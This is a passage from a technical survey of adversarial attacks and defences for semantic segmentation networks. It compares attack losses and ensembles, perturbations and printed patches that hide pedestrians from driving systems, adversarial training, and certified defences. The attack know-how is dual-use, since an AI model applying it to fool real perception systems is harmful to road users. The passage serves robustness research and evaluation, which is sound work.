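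With a budget of about 8/255 and 100 steps each, PGD lowered the mIoU of an undefended DeepLabV3 on Pascal VOC images to 6.8%, SegPGD to 2.7% and CosPGD to almost zero. The images show that PGD and SegPGD often spread one class over most of the picture but left the region that really belonged to that class correct. CosPGD lowered mIoU further because it changed that region too.

Croce and colleagues changed the loss itself. Their first loss was the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, here the model's probabilities and the correct answer. Its gradient shrinks to zero as p approaches zero, so confidently wrong pixels stop influencing the attack without any explicit weight. An attack on a segmenter needs this property, though it would be a serious defect in an attack on an image classifier, which would have no gradient to follow when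 it wanted to change a confidently wrong prediction. Their second loss, masked cross-entropy, drops the wrong pixels, much as dense adversary generation does. The third, balanced masked cross-entropy, also divides each pixel's loss by N(s), and so attacks the bound on mIoU.

The best loss depends on the perturbation budget. Against one adversarially trained model on Pascal VOC, the Jensen-Shannon attack left 88.7% of pixels correct at 4/255, and the masked attack, which ignores pixels that are already misclassified, left 89.2%. At 12/255, they left 38.6% and 31.5%. Croce and colleagues conjecture that under a large budget most misclassified pixels are far enough past the decision boundary to ignore safely, whereas under a small one many are just past it and become correct again. This agrees with what Gu and colleagues saw when they ignored misclassified pixels throughout the attack.

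In 2026 Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, replaced cross-entropy with a family of losses that has an adjustable parameter q:

L(p) = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

As q approaches 1, this loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For other values, the gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^(1−q), so its size at the true-class logit is p^(1−q)(1 − p). With q = 0, the loss is 1 − p and the gradient size is p(1 − p). The gradient sizes for the three pixels are then 0.09, 0.24 and 0.0099, so the barely correct pixel now has the largest gradient and the lost one has very little effect.

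To find which pixels a given q favours, set the derivative of (1 − q) ln p + ln(1 − p) to zero. The maximum is at

p = (1 − q) / (2 − q)

The peak is at 0.5 for q = 0 and at 0.75 for q = −2. It moves to zero as q approaches 1, which is the problem with cross-entropy. The table gives the share of the total gradient from each of the three pixels. Only the shares matter, because PGD discards the gradient's overall size.

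| Loss | p = 0.9 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6% | 36% | 59% |
| SegPGD, first step | 14% | 86% | 0% |
| SegPGD, halfway | 10% | 58% | 32% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 16% | 73% | 11% |
| Tsallis, q = 0 | 26% | 71% | 3% |
| Tsallis, q = −2 | 65% | 35% | 0% |

No single q was best for every model and budget, so TsallisPGD increases q linearly from −2 to 1 during the attack. The loss first emphasises the pixels where the model's confidence is highest and ends as ordinary cross-entropy. Matyasko and colleagues chose this schedule from six candidates using separate validation images and used it unchanged throughout.

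In *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attack less confident pixels first. Their attack starts with correct pixels whose confidence is below 0.8, often at the edges of objects, and raises that threshold step by step so that the errors spread inwards. They report an mIoU below 3% after ten steps against undefended networks on Pascal VOC, and found that attacking only the pixels with a confidence of 1 achieved very little. Nobody has yet compared this attack directly with the one that starts with confident pixels. Both orders could be right, because attacking an undefended network in ten steps is a different problem from attacking a hardened one in 300.

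### Running several attacks and keeping the worst

Different losses work best in different cases, so Croce and colleagues run three and keep the most damaging result. Their Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) runs 300 steps with each of the Jensen-Shannon, masked and balanced masked losses, using APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Each run takes 90 steps at twice the permitted ε, 90 at one and a half times and the last 120 at ε itself, projecting the result into the smaller range at each reduction. They start with a larger budget because the optimisation sometimes got stuck at the true one. This worked better than running all 300 steps at ε or restarting three times.

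To find the worst case for pixel accuracy, the tester takes the lowest of the three scores for each image. For mIoU, the choice of attack for one image affects which attack is worst for another, and there are too many combinations to try them all. SEA starts with the single attack that gives the lowest overall mIoU, goes through the images in random order, and switches an image to another attack whenever that lowers the overall mIoU. The mIoU stops falling after five to ten rounds. The result may not be the lowest possible, but the search takes almost no compute compared with the attacks, which need 900 gradient computations per image.

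The table shows pixel accuracy followed by mIoU, both in per cent, for three models that Croce and colleagues adversarially trained at 4/255. ADE20K is a harder benchmark with 150 classes and a background class. UPerNet and Segmenter are model architectures. The SEA figures come from Croce and colleagues, and the other two columns come from Matyasko and colleagues.

| Model and clean score | Budget | PGD on cross-entropy | TsallisPGD | SEA |
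|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, Pascal VOC (92.7 / 75.2) | 4/255 | 89.0 / 65.5 | 88.7 / 64.7 | 88.6 / 64.9 |
| | 8/255 | 77.2 / 45.8 | 72.8 / 39.0 | 71.7 / 34.6 |
| | 12/255 | 53.1 / 23.2 | 30.7 / 9.7 | 28.1 / 5.5 |
| UPerNet, ADE20K (70.5 / 31.7) | 4/255 | 57.5 / 19.8 | 55.8 / 18.9 | 55.5 / 17.2 |
| | 8/255 | 35.2 / 8.9 | 27.5 / 7.1 | 26.4 / 4.9 |
| | 12/255 | 13.2 / 2.5 | 3.4 / 0.8 | 3.1 / 0.4 |
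| Segmenter, ADE20K (69.1 / 28.7) | 4/255 | 57.0 / 17.3 | 55.4 / 16.5 | 55.3 / 14.9 |
| | 8/255 | 39.8 / 9.4 | 34.0 / 7.6 | 33.3 / 5.4 |
| | 12/255 | 19.8 / 3.9 | 9.1 / 2.0 | 8.9 / 1.1 |

On Pascal VOC, the choice of attack makes little difference at 4/255. At 12/255, the model seems to keep almost a third of its clean mIoU or less than a tenth, depending on the attack. The 71.7% accuracy at 8/255 is about what a model would get by labelling every pixel "background", but the mIoU of 34.6% shows that this model still segments much better than such a model would.

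Undefended models lose most of their mIoU at far smaller perturbation budgets. On Pascal VOC, SEA reduced the mIoU of a normally trained UPerNet from 77.2% to 36.9% at 0.25/255, 8.6% at 0.5/255 and 0.6% at 1/255. On Cityscapes, Matyasko and colleagues reduced the mIoU of a normally trained PSPNet from 68.6% to 5.6% at 0.25/255 and to zero at 1/255.

TsallisPGD had the best average rank of the six single attacks that Matyasko and colleagues compared, over 21 combinations of model and budget. It was best or tied for best on accuracy in 16 of them and on mIoU in 13. They did not compare it with the full SEA ensemble, which gives the lower mIoU in every row but one of the table. Part of the reason is that SEA makes three runs to TsallisPGD's one, and part is its balanced loss. On the Pascal VOC model at 12/255, that loss alone left more pixels correct than TsallisPGD did (36.9% against 30.7%)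 but gave a lower mIoU (6.7% against 9.7%). A class-balanced Tsallis loss would be an obvious thing to try. On the same model and budget, combining several runs with different fixed values of q brought accuracy down to 27.2%, slightly below SEA's 28.1%, so SEA has not found the worst case either.

Comparisons between attacks also depend on how each one takes its steps. Croce and colleagues ran CosPGD with ordinary PGD steps, which reduced the Pascal VOC model's mIoU to 26.4% at 12/255. When Matyasko and colleagues gave CosPGD the same adaptive steps and shrinking budget as every other attack, the mIoU fell to 12.6%. So a good part of SEA's advantage over CosPGD in the original comparison came from the optimiser rather than the new losses. The ranking of the older attacks also differs between the two studies. SegPGD was at least as strong as CosPGD in every case Croce and colleagues tried,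 but CosPGD ranked higher on average in the tests by Matyasko and colleagues, as it had in its inventors' tests. Someone comparing two losses should therefore hold everything else fixed, and someone testing a model should use the best optimiser available with each loss.

SEA contains only white-box attacks. If a model's gradients are uninformative, whether by design or by accident, all three runs can fail, making the model look more robust than it is. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this but think it is rarely a problem with adversarially trained models. They left adding a black-box attack to future work.

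### The smallest sufficient change

All of these attacks fix the budget and maximise the damage. A tester can also fix the damage and look for the smallest change that causes it. Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, write the problem as

min ‖δ‖∞ subject to PE(f(x + δ), y) ≥ μ

where PE is the share of pixels the model f gets wrong and μ is the required share, for instance 99%. The best-known attack of this kind is ALMAProx, from *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attacks for Semantic Segmentation* by Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2023). It turns the requirement into penalties, adds them to the size of the change and minimises the total. Halmosi and Jelasity describe it as fairly expensive but accurate.

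They run several attacks on each image and keep the smallest change that reached the required error. If no attack reached it, they count the size as infinite. They then plot, for every size of change, the share of images that need a larger one. A reader can look up any budget on the curve, so the tester does not have to guess which one matters. The same runs also yield curves for lower levels of error, such as 90%, but these are less reliable because the attacks were designed to reach 99%.

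ALMAProx made an undefended PSPNet misclassify 99.2% of the pixels in one randomly chosen street scene with a change of 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.28 of a single brightness level in an 8-bit image. Saving the picture as an ordinary 8-bit file would round this change away, along with any change within the 0.25/255 budget in the results above. These results show how unstable the network is, but an attacker who has to save the picture as such a file could not use the changes as they stand.

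Researchers disagree about when a change becomes visible. Halmosi and Jelasity put the threshold at about 0.015, or four levels, and call changes of 0.03 "rather visible". Gu and colleagues describe changes of that size, roughly the standard budget of 8/255, as imperceptible. The threshold surely depends on the picture, and researchers whose threat model requires the change to go unnoticed should report who checked whether it was visible.

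The minimum-change tests also show why one attack is not enough. On two adversarially trained models, ALMAProx failed to reach 99% error on a large share of the images. Dense adversary generation, normally the weaker method, did best on those two models. Halmosi and Jelasity suspect that the training had distorted the gradients in a way that happened to disturb ALMAProx more. When they attacked the features inside the network as well as its output, the mIoU of one of the two models fell to 0.7%, compared with 14.7% under PGD with the same 120 steps.

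Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, combined ten attacks, including an earlier four-loss version of SEA and several minimum-change attacks, whose perturbations they limited to 8/255. No single attack was strongest in every case. Plain cross-entropy paired with Adam, an optimiser normally used to train networks, did more damage than any of the four SEA losses on a DeepLabV3 trained entirely on SegPGD examples. The gradient argument against cross-entropy is sound, but a tester still needs to include that loss.

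### Small objects fail first

Halmosi and colleagues also found a fault in the usual way of computing mIoU. Testers add up a class's pixels over all images before dividing, so large objects count for more than small ones. For example, suppose two photographs each contain one bird. Under attack, the model perfectly labels the first bird, which covers 90,000 pixels, but entirely misses the second, which covers 1,000. The IoU for birds is then 90,000/91,000, or about 99%. Computing the IoU for each image and then averaging gives 50%.

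They compared the two versions of mIoU on the smaller of the Pascal VOC models that Croce and colleagues had trained, the UPerNet in the table above. Under the ten attacks, class-wise mIoU fell from 72.1% to 32.8%, and image-wise mIoU fell from 74.1% to 13.2%. They attribute the larger image-wise drop to the model being robust on large objects but not on small ones, and the predicted masks they show support this. In one pair of photographs, the model under attack still segments most of a large bird but misses small birds.

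Image-wise mIoU can be higher than class-wise mIoU. Under attack, a PSPNet trained on SegPGD examples scored 13.3% image-wise and 5.9% class-wise. It classified 46% of all pixels correctly but only 9% of those outside the background class, so most of the pixels it got right were background.

This bias is dangerous in road scenes. A pedestrian 40 metres away covers about a sixteenth as many pixels as one 10 metres away, and so has about a sixteenth of the influence on the class-wise score, even though distant pedestrians are the ones the car still has time to brake for. A test should therefore report both versions of mIoU. If certain objects matter most, it should also report the share of those objects that the model misses, grouped by size. For image-wise scores, the tester also has to state how to count a class that appears in neither the true nor the predicted segmentation, because its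 IoU is 0/0.

Papers also prepare images differently. Croce and colleagues resize and crop them, Gu and colleagues process overlapping tiles, and Halmosi and colleagues scale the longer side to 512 pixels without cropping. These differences alone can change the score of the same copy of a model from one paper to another.

### Erasing pedestrians

The attacks so far try to make as many pixels wrong as possible. An attacker who wants a car to miss a pedestrian needs only a few wrong pixels, and would prefer the rest of the scene to look normal. In 2017 Metzen, Kumar and colleagues showed in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* that a single, barely visible noise pattern can hide pedestrians in many street scenes. They computed the pattern on training images, using as the target the network's own prediction with each pedestrian replaced by whatever lay next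 to them, such as road or pavement. When added to new images, the pattern removed most pedestrians and left the rest of the segmentation largely unchanged. A second pattern made the network output nearly the same false street scene regardless of the input image.

mIoU would hardly change, as with the hidden pedestrian in the road-scene threat model, so the tester should count the pedestrian pixels that disappear and, separately, the other pixels that change. The pattern has to cover the entire image, so the attacker in that threat model, who has only a poster, could not use it.

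### Patches and context

For a patch, the attacker replaces part of the image outright:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

The mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and p is the patch's content. PGD works as before, except that it updates only p, whose values need only be valid colours. A tester should compute the score from pixels outside the patch. Pixels inside it no longer show the original scene (a poster might now cover a wall, for example), so misclassifying them proves little.

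A poster on a wall can change the label of a person several metres away because segmenters use context. A grey area might be road or roof, and the network classifies it partly by its surroundings. A stack of ten ordinary 3-by-3 filters at full resolution carries information only ten pixels in each direction, which is too little for this. Designers therefore shrink the internal image and space out the points of each filter. If the internal image is an eighth of the input's width and height and the filter's points are four positions apart, one layer reaches 32 input pixels in each direction. PSPNet also averages features over large regions, including the whole picture, and feeds the averages back to every position.

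Such an average lets a patch affect pixels far from it. Suppose a feature has the value 1 across the image, and a patch covering 5% of the image raises the value to 41 inside the patch. The average rises from 1 to 3, and every pixel receives the altered average.

In *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, Nakka and Salzmann (2020) made networks mislabel objects by changing only a small region that did not overlap with them. More accurate networks were more sensitive to this attack because they draw on a larger context. Song and colleagues point out that context can also help the defender, since surrounding pixels may correct a local error. Context helps when the errors are scattered and the surroundings are intact, but it does harm when the attacker controls a part of the surroundings that the network relies on.

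A printed poster is harder to make effective than a digital patch because the camera records it from changing distances and angles, in changing light, and the printer cannot reproduce every colour. Attackers prepare for this with a method called expectation over transformation, which applies random changes to the patch at each step, such as changes of position, size and brightness, and updates the patch using the average gradient. This makes the patch less effective in any one view but effective in more views.

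The most relevant road tests are those of Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), who tried digital and printed patches on segmentation networks for autonomous driving. They first placed digital patches in Cityscapes images. Then they optimised patches for particular places in CARLA, a driving simulator, using the exact position of a billboard relative to the camera. Finally, they printed a patch on a real billboard and filmed it outdoors from a car. Their patches did more damage than earlier ones in the digital tests, but were much less effective on the real road. They questioned the practical importance of such attacks for driving.

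That result tempers the near-zero scores in the digital tests, but it covers only the patches tested, and a failed attack does not show that a better one would fail too. The history of digital attacks on segmenters gives some reason for caution. Anyone repeating the outdoor test should also film an ordinary advertisement of the same size in the same place, since any billboard hides part of the scene and may worsen the segmentation slightly. The attack's effect is the difference between the two results, measured on the pedestrians and over the range of distances in the threat model.

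## Defending a segmentation model

The owner of a segmentation model can train it on attacked images, prove that small changes to an image won't change some of its predictions, or check for inputs that seem tampered with. Each option reduces accuracy on ordinary images, takes computing time or raises false alarms. Some published defences gave almost no protection when other researchers attacked them properly.

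### Adversarial training and the failure of DDC-AT

In 2021 Xu, Zhao and Jia published dynamic divide-and-conquer adversarial training (DDC-AT), the first thorough attempt to adapt adversarial training to segmentation. During training, the method adds branches to the network and dynamically sorts pixels among them. Each training batch is half adversarial and half clean. The trained networks labelled clean images about as well as ordinary networks and also seemed to resist attacks. This surprised Halmosi and colleagues, because robust image classifiers are normally less accurate on clean images, and they suspected that the tests had been too weak.

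When Croce and colleagues ran their attack ensemble SEA on the DDC-AT network for Pascal VOC, its pixel accuracy fell from over 90% to 0% with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and to 0.2% with a quarter of that budget. A tester could easily have missed the problem in a DDC-AT network trained on Cityscapes. Its image-wise mIoU was 49.6% on clean images and still 45.3% under dense adversary generation with small steps, but only 0.6% under an attack by Halmosi and colleagues that turns the network's logits away from the correct answer. Halmosi and Jelasity had already concluded in 2023 that DDC-AT merely obfuscates gradients, which makes them less useful to an attacker without making the predictions stable.

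The clean images in each batch seem to be largely responsible for the weak robustness. Halmosi and colleagues used three-step PGD to train PSPNets on Pascal VOC. Under their ten attacks, the network trained on half-clean batches got 0.5% of pixels right, and the one trained only on adversarial examples got 39.3%. With SegPGD training, the figures were 0.2% and 46.2%. But the all-adversarial PGD network was much less accurate on clean images, with an mIoU of 24.3%, compared with 66.7% for the half-clean network.

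### Starting from a robust backbone

Croce and colleagues achieved a much better trade-off by changing the network's initial weights. A segmentation network has a backbone, which extracts features from the image, and a decoder, which turns those features into a label for each pixel. Designers usually take the backbone from a classifier trained on ImageNet. Croce and colleagues took theirs from an ImageNet classifier that had been adversarially trained, and initialised the decoder randomly. They then trained the whole network only on adversarial examples, made with PGD on cross-entropy at 4/255. They call the method PIR-AT, for pre-trained ImageNet robust adversarial training.

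The table compares the two starting points for a UPerNet on Pascal VOC. Scores are pixel accuracy followed by mIoU under SEA, both in per cent. The cost column is epochs (passes through the training data) × (attack steps + 1), so 50 epochs of ordinary training, with no attack steps, would count as 50.

| Backbone | Attack steps | Epochs | Cost | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
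| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 150 | 93.4 / 77.4 | 2.6 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 150 | 92.9 / 75.9 | 86.7 / 60.8 | 50.2 / 21.0 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 900 | 93.1 / 76.3 | 86.5 / 59.6 | 44.1 / 16.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 300 | 91.9 / 73.1 | 86.7 / 59.0 | 65.3 / 28.2 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 300 | 92.7 / 75.2 | 88.6 / 64.9 | 71.7 / 34.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 1,800 | 92.8 / 75.5 | 88.6 / 64.8 | 71.5 / 35.1 |

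The model in the first row fails completely, although two attack steps and 50 epochs are enough to make an ImageNet classifier robust. So training only on adversarial examples is not sufficient either, probably because a segmenter is harder to attack than a classifier. The inner attack has to change more than 200,000 predictions in two steps, so it produces weak examples. A network can learn to withstand these and still be vulnerable to a longer attack.

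A robust backbone helps because small changes to the image already move its features less. As a classifier, the ordinary backbone had 80.9% accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs and 0% under attack at 4/255, while the robust one had 72.7% and 49.5%. Training then has to preserve this robustness while the model learns segmentation, which is presumably easier than creating it from scratch. On Pascal VOC, the main benefit is faster training, since a model that starts from an ordinary backbone reaches almost the same scores with six times as many epochs. The cost column leaves out the adversarial training of the ImageNet classifier, but anyone can download such classifiers.

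On clean images, the five-step model's accuracy is only 0.7 points lower than a normally trained UPerNet's, and its mIoU is two points lower. The choice of backbone matters more. A PSPNet whose robust backbone had only 35% robust accuracy on ImageNet reached 50.6% pixel accuracy and 11.2% mIoU at 8/255.

Unlike DDC-AT, these models have withstood other researchers' attempts to break them. The ten attacks of Halmosi and colleagues left the larger of two PIR-AT models with 70.6% of its pixels correct at 8/255. Croce and colleagues also checked for obfuscated gradients by attacking a PIR-AT model for ADE20K with perturbations computed on other models. If the model's own gradients were misleading, these perturbations might have done more damage than the white-box attack, SEA, but they did far less. At 12/255, perturbations from another adversarially trained model left 57.4% of pixels correct,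 while SEA left 8.9%.

The models are weaker outside the background class, where the larger Pascal VOC model kept 55.5% of pixels correct under the ten attacks. The comparison of class-wise and image-wise mIoU showed that models of this kind lose small objects first. PIR-AT also lowers clean performance on ADE20K, from 41.1% mIoU for a normally trained UPerNet to 31.7% for the PIR-AT version. Still, the PIR-AT models were the first robust ones for that benchmark, and 32 epochs of training from a robust backbone gave better robustness at 4/255 than 128 epochs from an ordinary one.

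### A stronger attack inside the training loop

Croce and colleagues tried to improve adversarial training by using their own segmentation losses in the inner attack, but these gave no gain over cross-entropy. They had expected this for the Jensen-Shannon loss, because its gradient vanishes at pixels the model gets confidently wrong, which leaves little for training to correct.

Song and colleagues had more success in 2026 with EroSeg-AT, which trains on examples from their erosion attack, the one that starts at low-confidence pixels and spreads outwards. The attack also gives foreground pixels a weight of 0.7 and background pixels 0.3. With seven attack steps in training, a DeepLabV3 on Pascal VOC reached these mIoU scores at 8/255:

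| Training | Clean | CW | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2 | 12.9 | 8.6 | 5.5 |
| With PGD | 65.8 | 52.6 | 38.0 | 25.1 |
| With EroSeg | 71.5 | 54.6 | 39.9 | 26.6 |

CW is an attack that Carlini and Wagner originally designed for image classifiers. EroSeg-AT scores one to two points higher than plain PGD training under attack and almost six points higher on clean images, so it seems to help preserve performance on clean images more than it improves robustness.

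We don't yet know whether models trained with EroSeg-AT are robust. Song and colleagues report no tests of them against SEA, any minimum-change attack or their own erosion attack. The score in the last row drops by 13 points between 10 and 20 steps of PGD, so it was still falling quickly when the attack stopped. Their PSPNet for Cityscapes fell from 31.6% to 21.4% over the same interval. Gu and colleagues attacked a PSPNet for longer, and its score fell in much the same way at first, then reached 4.0% after 100 steps. EroSeg-AT also minimises the loss on clean and adversarial images together, and mixing the two caused the problem in the earlier models. Anyone who wants to use EroSeg-AT should first test the trained model with SEA.

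### A certificate for each pixel

A stronger attack may still break a model defended by adversarial training. Randomised smoothing rules out such attacks within a stated ℓ2 radius. In principle, it extends to segmentation by running the network on many noisy copies of the image and taking a vote at each pixel. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) shows why the obvious ways of doing this fail and proposes SegCertify, a method that works on full-size street scenes.

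Taking a majority vote over noisy copies of an image is unlikely to work if each whole segmentation counts as a single label. A Cityscapes image has 1024 by 2048 pixels, about 2.1 million. If noise changed each pixel's label in only one copy out of 100,000, an average copy would contain about 21 changed pixels, so hardly any two copies would have the same segmentation and none would win a majority.

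The alternative is to certify every pixel separately, but then a single unstable pixel reduces the radius for the whole image to zero. Certifying pixels separately also creates a multiple-testing problem. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues has up to a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate, which is acceptable for one label but allows about 2,100 false certificates in an image of 2.1 million pixels.

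SegCertify deals with unstable pixels by abstaining. It fixes a threshold τ, at least one half, and gives a pixel a label only if it can show that the top class would win more than a share τ of all possible noisy copies. Every pixel with a label then has the same radius,

R = σΦ⁻¹(τ)

With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, for instance, R is 0.17. The other pixels stay blank.

To address the multiple-testing problem, Fischer and colleagues require stronger evidence for each pixel. Suppose τ = 0.75 and there are 100 noisy copies. A pixel tested on its own would pass at the 0.1% level if 89 copies agreed. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 0.1% by the number of pixels, which raises the requirement to 98 agreeing copies for each pixel. SegCertify normally uses Holm's correction, which starts with the pixels that have the strongest evidence and divides only by the number not yet passed.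 Once 90% of the pixels have passed, 97 agreeing copies are enough for the rest. The chance that the image contains any false certificate is then at most 0.1%.

On 100 Cityscapes images, SegCertify labelled 88% of pixels correctly with a guaranteed radius of 0.17, abstained on 11%, and had an mIoU of 59%. An ordinary network of the same design labelled 97% correctly and had an mIoU of 81%. Most of the loss in mIoU comes from training the network on noisy images, since the noise-trained network had an mIoU of 57% even without certification. Pascal Context, a benchmark of everyday photographs with 59 classes, was harder, with accuracy falling from 77% to 55% and mIoU from 42% to 22%. Certifying one street scene took 93 seconds.

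Shrinking the image before segmenting it averages out some of the noise. At full size, doubling the noise to σ = 0.5 cut the mIoU on Cityscapes to 6%, but at half the width and height, the mIoU was still 54%, with a radius of 0.34.

The abstentions cluster at boundaries between classes, and most of a small object lies close to a boundary. With the 50-degree camera assumed in the road-scene threat model, a person half a metre wide and 40 metres away is about 27 pixels across in a full-size Cityscapes image, so no part of them is more than 14 pixels from a boundary. An owner who cares about pedestrians should therefore ask for the abstention rate on pedestrian pixels, which an overall rate of 11% does not show.

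The radius is also very small for an image of this size. If a change with an ℓ2 norm of 0.17 is spread evenly over all 6.3 million values, each value changes by less than a fiftieth of a brightness level. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 79, more than 400 times the certified radius, so SegCertify's guarantee does not cover the attacks that PIR-AT partly withstands.

### Counting how many pixels can change at once

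SegCertify checks separately for each pixel whether any perturbation within the radius could change its label. But an attacker can apply only one perturbation to the whole image, and one that changes a pixel at the left edge may have no effect at the right. A collective certificate uses this to limit how many pixels can change together. Schuchardt and colleagues developed one in 2022, called LocalizedLP, which relies on a pixel's label depending mostly on its surroundings. It is very slow, using 153,600 noisy copies and taking 1,204 seconds per image on Cityscapes. Fischer and colleagues also doubted that the approach suits modern segmentation models, because these models use the whole image to label each pixel.

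Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, found a much faster way to count, but it needs a special kind of network. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. Ordinary networks satisfy this only for very large values of L. Massena and colleagues built a version of DeepLabV3 in which every layer is 1-Lipschitz, which makes the whole network 1-Lipschitz.

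Suppose a pixel's highest logit exceeds the second highest by a margin M. The cheapest way to change the label is to lower the first by M/2 and raise the second by M/2, which moves the output by M/√2 in the ℓ2 norm. The input must then move at least

r = M / (√2 · L)

and this is the pixel's certified radius. If the network already gets the pixel wrong, the radius counts as zero.

The outputs for different pixels are separate coordinates of one long vector, so the squares of these distances add up. An attacker with budget ε can change a set of pixels only if their squared radii sum to at most ε². Adding up the squared radii from the smallest, and stopping before the total exceeds ε², gives the largest such set.

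Suppose four pixels have radii 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and the budget is 0.25. The squares of the first three radii sum to 0 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, which is within the squared budget of 0.0625. Adding the fourth raises the sum to 0.21, which exceeds it. At most three pixels can therefore be wrong, so the method certifies an accuracy of one in four.

Checking each pixel separately would give the same answer here, because only the last radius exceeds 0.25. With a budget of 0.21, the answers differ. Three pixels still have radii below the budget, but the squared budget is now 0.0441, less than the 0.05 needed to change all three. The attacker can change at most two pixels, so the certified accuracy is one half, although the bound does not identify which two.

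The whole computation takes one run of the network and a sort. Massena and colleagues compared it with SegCertify on Cityscapes images of 1024 by 1024 pixels. They ran SegCertify on an ordinary DeepLabV3. The table shows certified pixel accuracy, with abstentions counted as errors.

| ℓ2 budget | Method | Network runs | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz | 1 | 81.8% | 0.1 s |
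| | SegCertify | 60 | 53.5% | 59.8 s |
| | SegCertify | 80 | 83.1% | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz | 1 | 77.3% | 0.1 s |
| | SegCertify | 60 | 38.9% | 60.3 s |
| | SegCertify | 120 | 84.8% | 63.3 s |

SegCertify does badly with 60 runs, each on a noisy copy of the image, mainly because it then needs heavy noise, a requirement that has little to do with the network. With a million pixels to test, even a unanimous vote across 60 runs supports a threshold τ of only about 0.71, so certifying a radius of 0.17 takes noise of at least σ = 0.31, which destroys a lot of detail. With 120 runs, σ = 0.17 is enough.

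The Lipschitz method is about 600 times faster than SegCertify, but some of that gap probably comes from the software. Going from 60 to 120 network runs added only three seconds, so SegCertify must spend most of its minute on something else, most likely computing a separate p-value for each of a million pixels. A lookup table could replace that work, since 120 copies give only 121 possible vote counts. SegCertify would still need dozens of network runs where the Lipschitz method needs one, which makes it too slow for many live systems.

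The Lipschitz constraint makes a network less expressive. Trained purely for accuracy, the Lipschitz DeepLabV3 labelled 92.1% of pixels correctly and reached 51.8% mIoU on clean Cityscapes images, against 94.4% and 64.6% for an unconstrained one. It was still not robust enough for useful certificates, so the certified results come from networks trained for larger margins, which lowers accuracy further. The method also rules out most transformers, because standard attention layers are not Lipschitz. Massena and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard for their networks to match smoothed ones that use many samples or a diffusion model. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) studies smoothing combined with a diffusion model.

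The method's guarantees for a single class can be weak. For "person" on Cityscapes, the IoU was 47.4% without an attack, and the guaranteed minimum was 31.8% at a budget of 0.01, 11.4% at 0.05 and 3.8% at 0.1, even though the method certifies over 80% of all pixels at that last budget. In a test on images of polyps in the bowel, it could guarantee only that an attacker with a budget of 0.1 would hide no more than 61% of the polyp pixels.

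These figures are lower bounds, and real attacks do less damage. Massena and colleagues ran three attacks on 500 photographs of cats and dogs and kept the worst result for each. Accuracy under attack stayed above the certified level, and the gap widened as the budget grew. Part of the gap exists because the bound assumes an output change that perhaps no actual image produces. Weak attacks may explain the rest. Still, the bound is not especially loose by the standards of the field, since smoothing needed more than 1,000 samples per image to do better on the same network.

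### Certified defences against patches

None of these certified radii covers an adversarial patch such as a printed poster. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first certificates for patch attacks on segmentation models. Its method, Demasked Smoothing, hides parts of the image, reconstructs them with an inpainting model, segments the reconstructed images and compares the segmentations. It works with any segmentation model without retraining.

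In recovery mode, the defence aims to output the right label despite the patch. It divides the image into columns as wide as the largest permitted patch and makes five masked copies. The first copy shows only columns 1, 6, 11 and so on, the second shows only columns 2, 7, 12 and so on, and the other three continue the pattern, so each column is visible in exactly one copy. A patch can touch at most two neighbouring columns, so it can affect at most two copies. If the model gives a pixel the same label in all five copies of the clean image, at least three copies will still produce that label after the attack, and the majority label will not change.

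The method loses accuracy on clean images because each copy shows only a fifth of the picture and the inpainting model has to generate the rest. On ADE20K, with a strong transformer as the segmenter, clean mIoU fell from 53.1% to 24.9%. The method certified the correct label for 46% of pixels against patches covering 0.5% of the image.

Detection mode gives a weaker guarantee but leaves the segmenter's output unchanged. Each masked copy now hides a single strip, and the strips overlap so that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is. The system raises an alert at any pixel where the prediction for a masked copy differs from the ordinary segmentation. If all copies agreed on a pixel before the attack, a patch that changes its label is certain to trigger an alert, because the copy with the patch hidden still gives the original label. For patches covering 1% of the image, this guarantee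 held for 63.5% of correctly labelled pixels. Clean mIoU stays at 53.1%, but the system raised false alerts on 20% of correctly labelled pixels in clean images.

Large regions are again the easiest to certify. Detection mode certified an average of 33% of each class's pixels across all classes, and 57% across classes such as road and sky that fill much of the picture. Recovery mode certified 13% and 41%. Part of the gap between large and small regions is unavoidable, because a patch may cover a small object entirely, so that even a person couldn't label it. Yatsura and colleagues report these percentages rather than a certified mIoU because an attacker might turn any uncertified pixel into a false positive for any class, which makes the lower bound on mIoU useless.

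The proof covers every attack within the stated patch size, including adaptive ones, so testing particular patches could only reveal a bug. It does not stop an attacker who wants to trigger alerts. For example, someone might put up a poster so that the detector correctly raises an alert and the car stops relying on its camera.

### Checking whether overlapping crops agree

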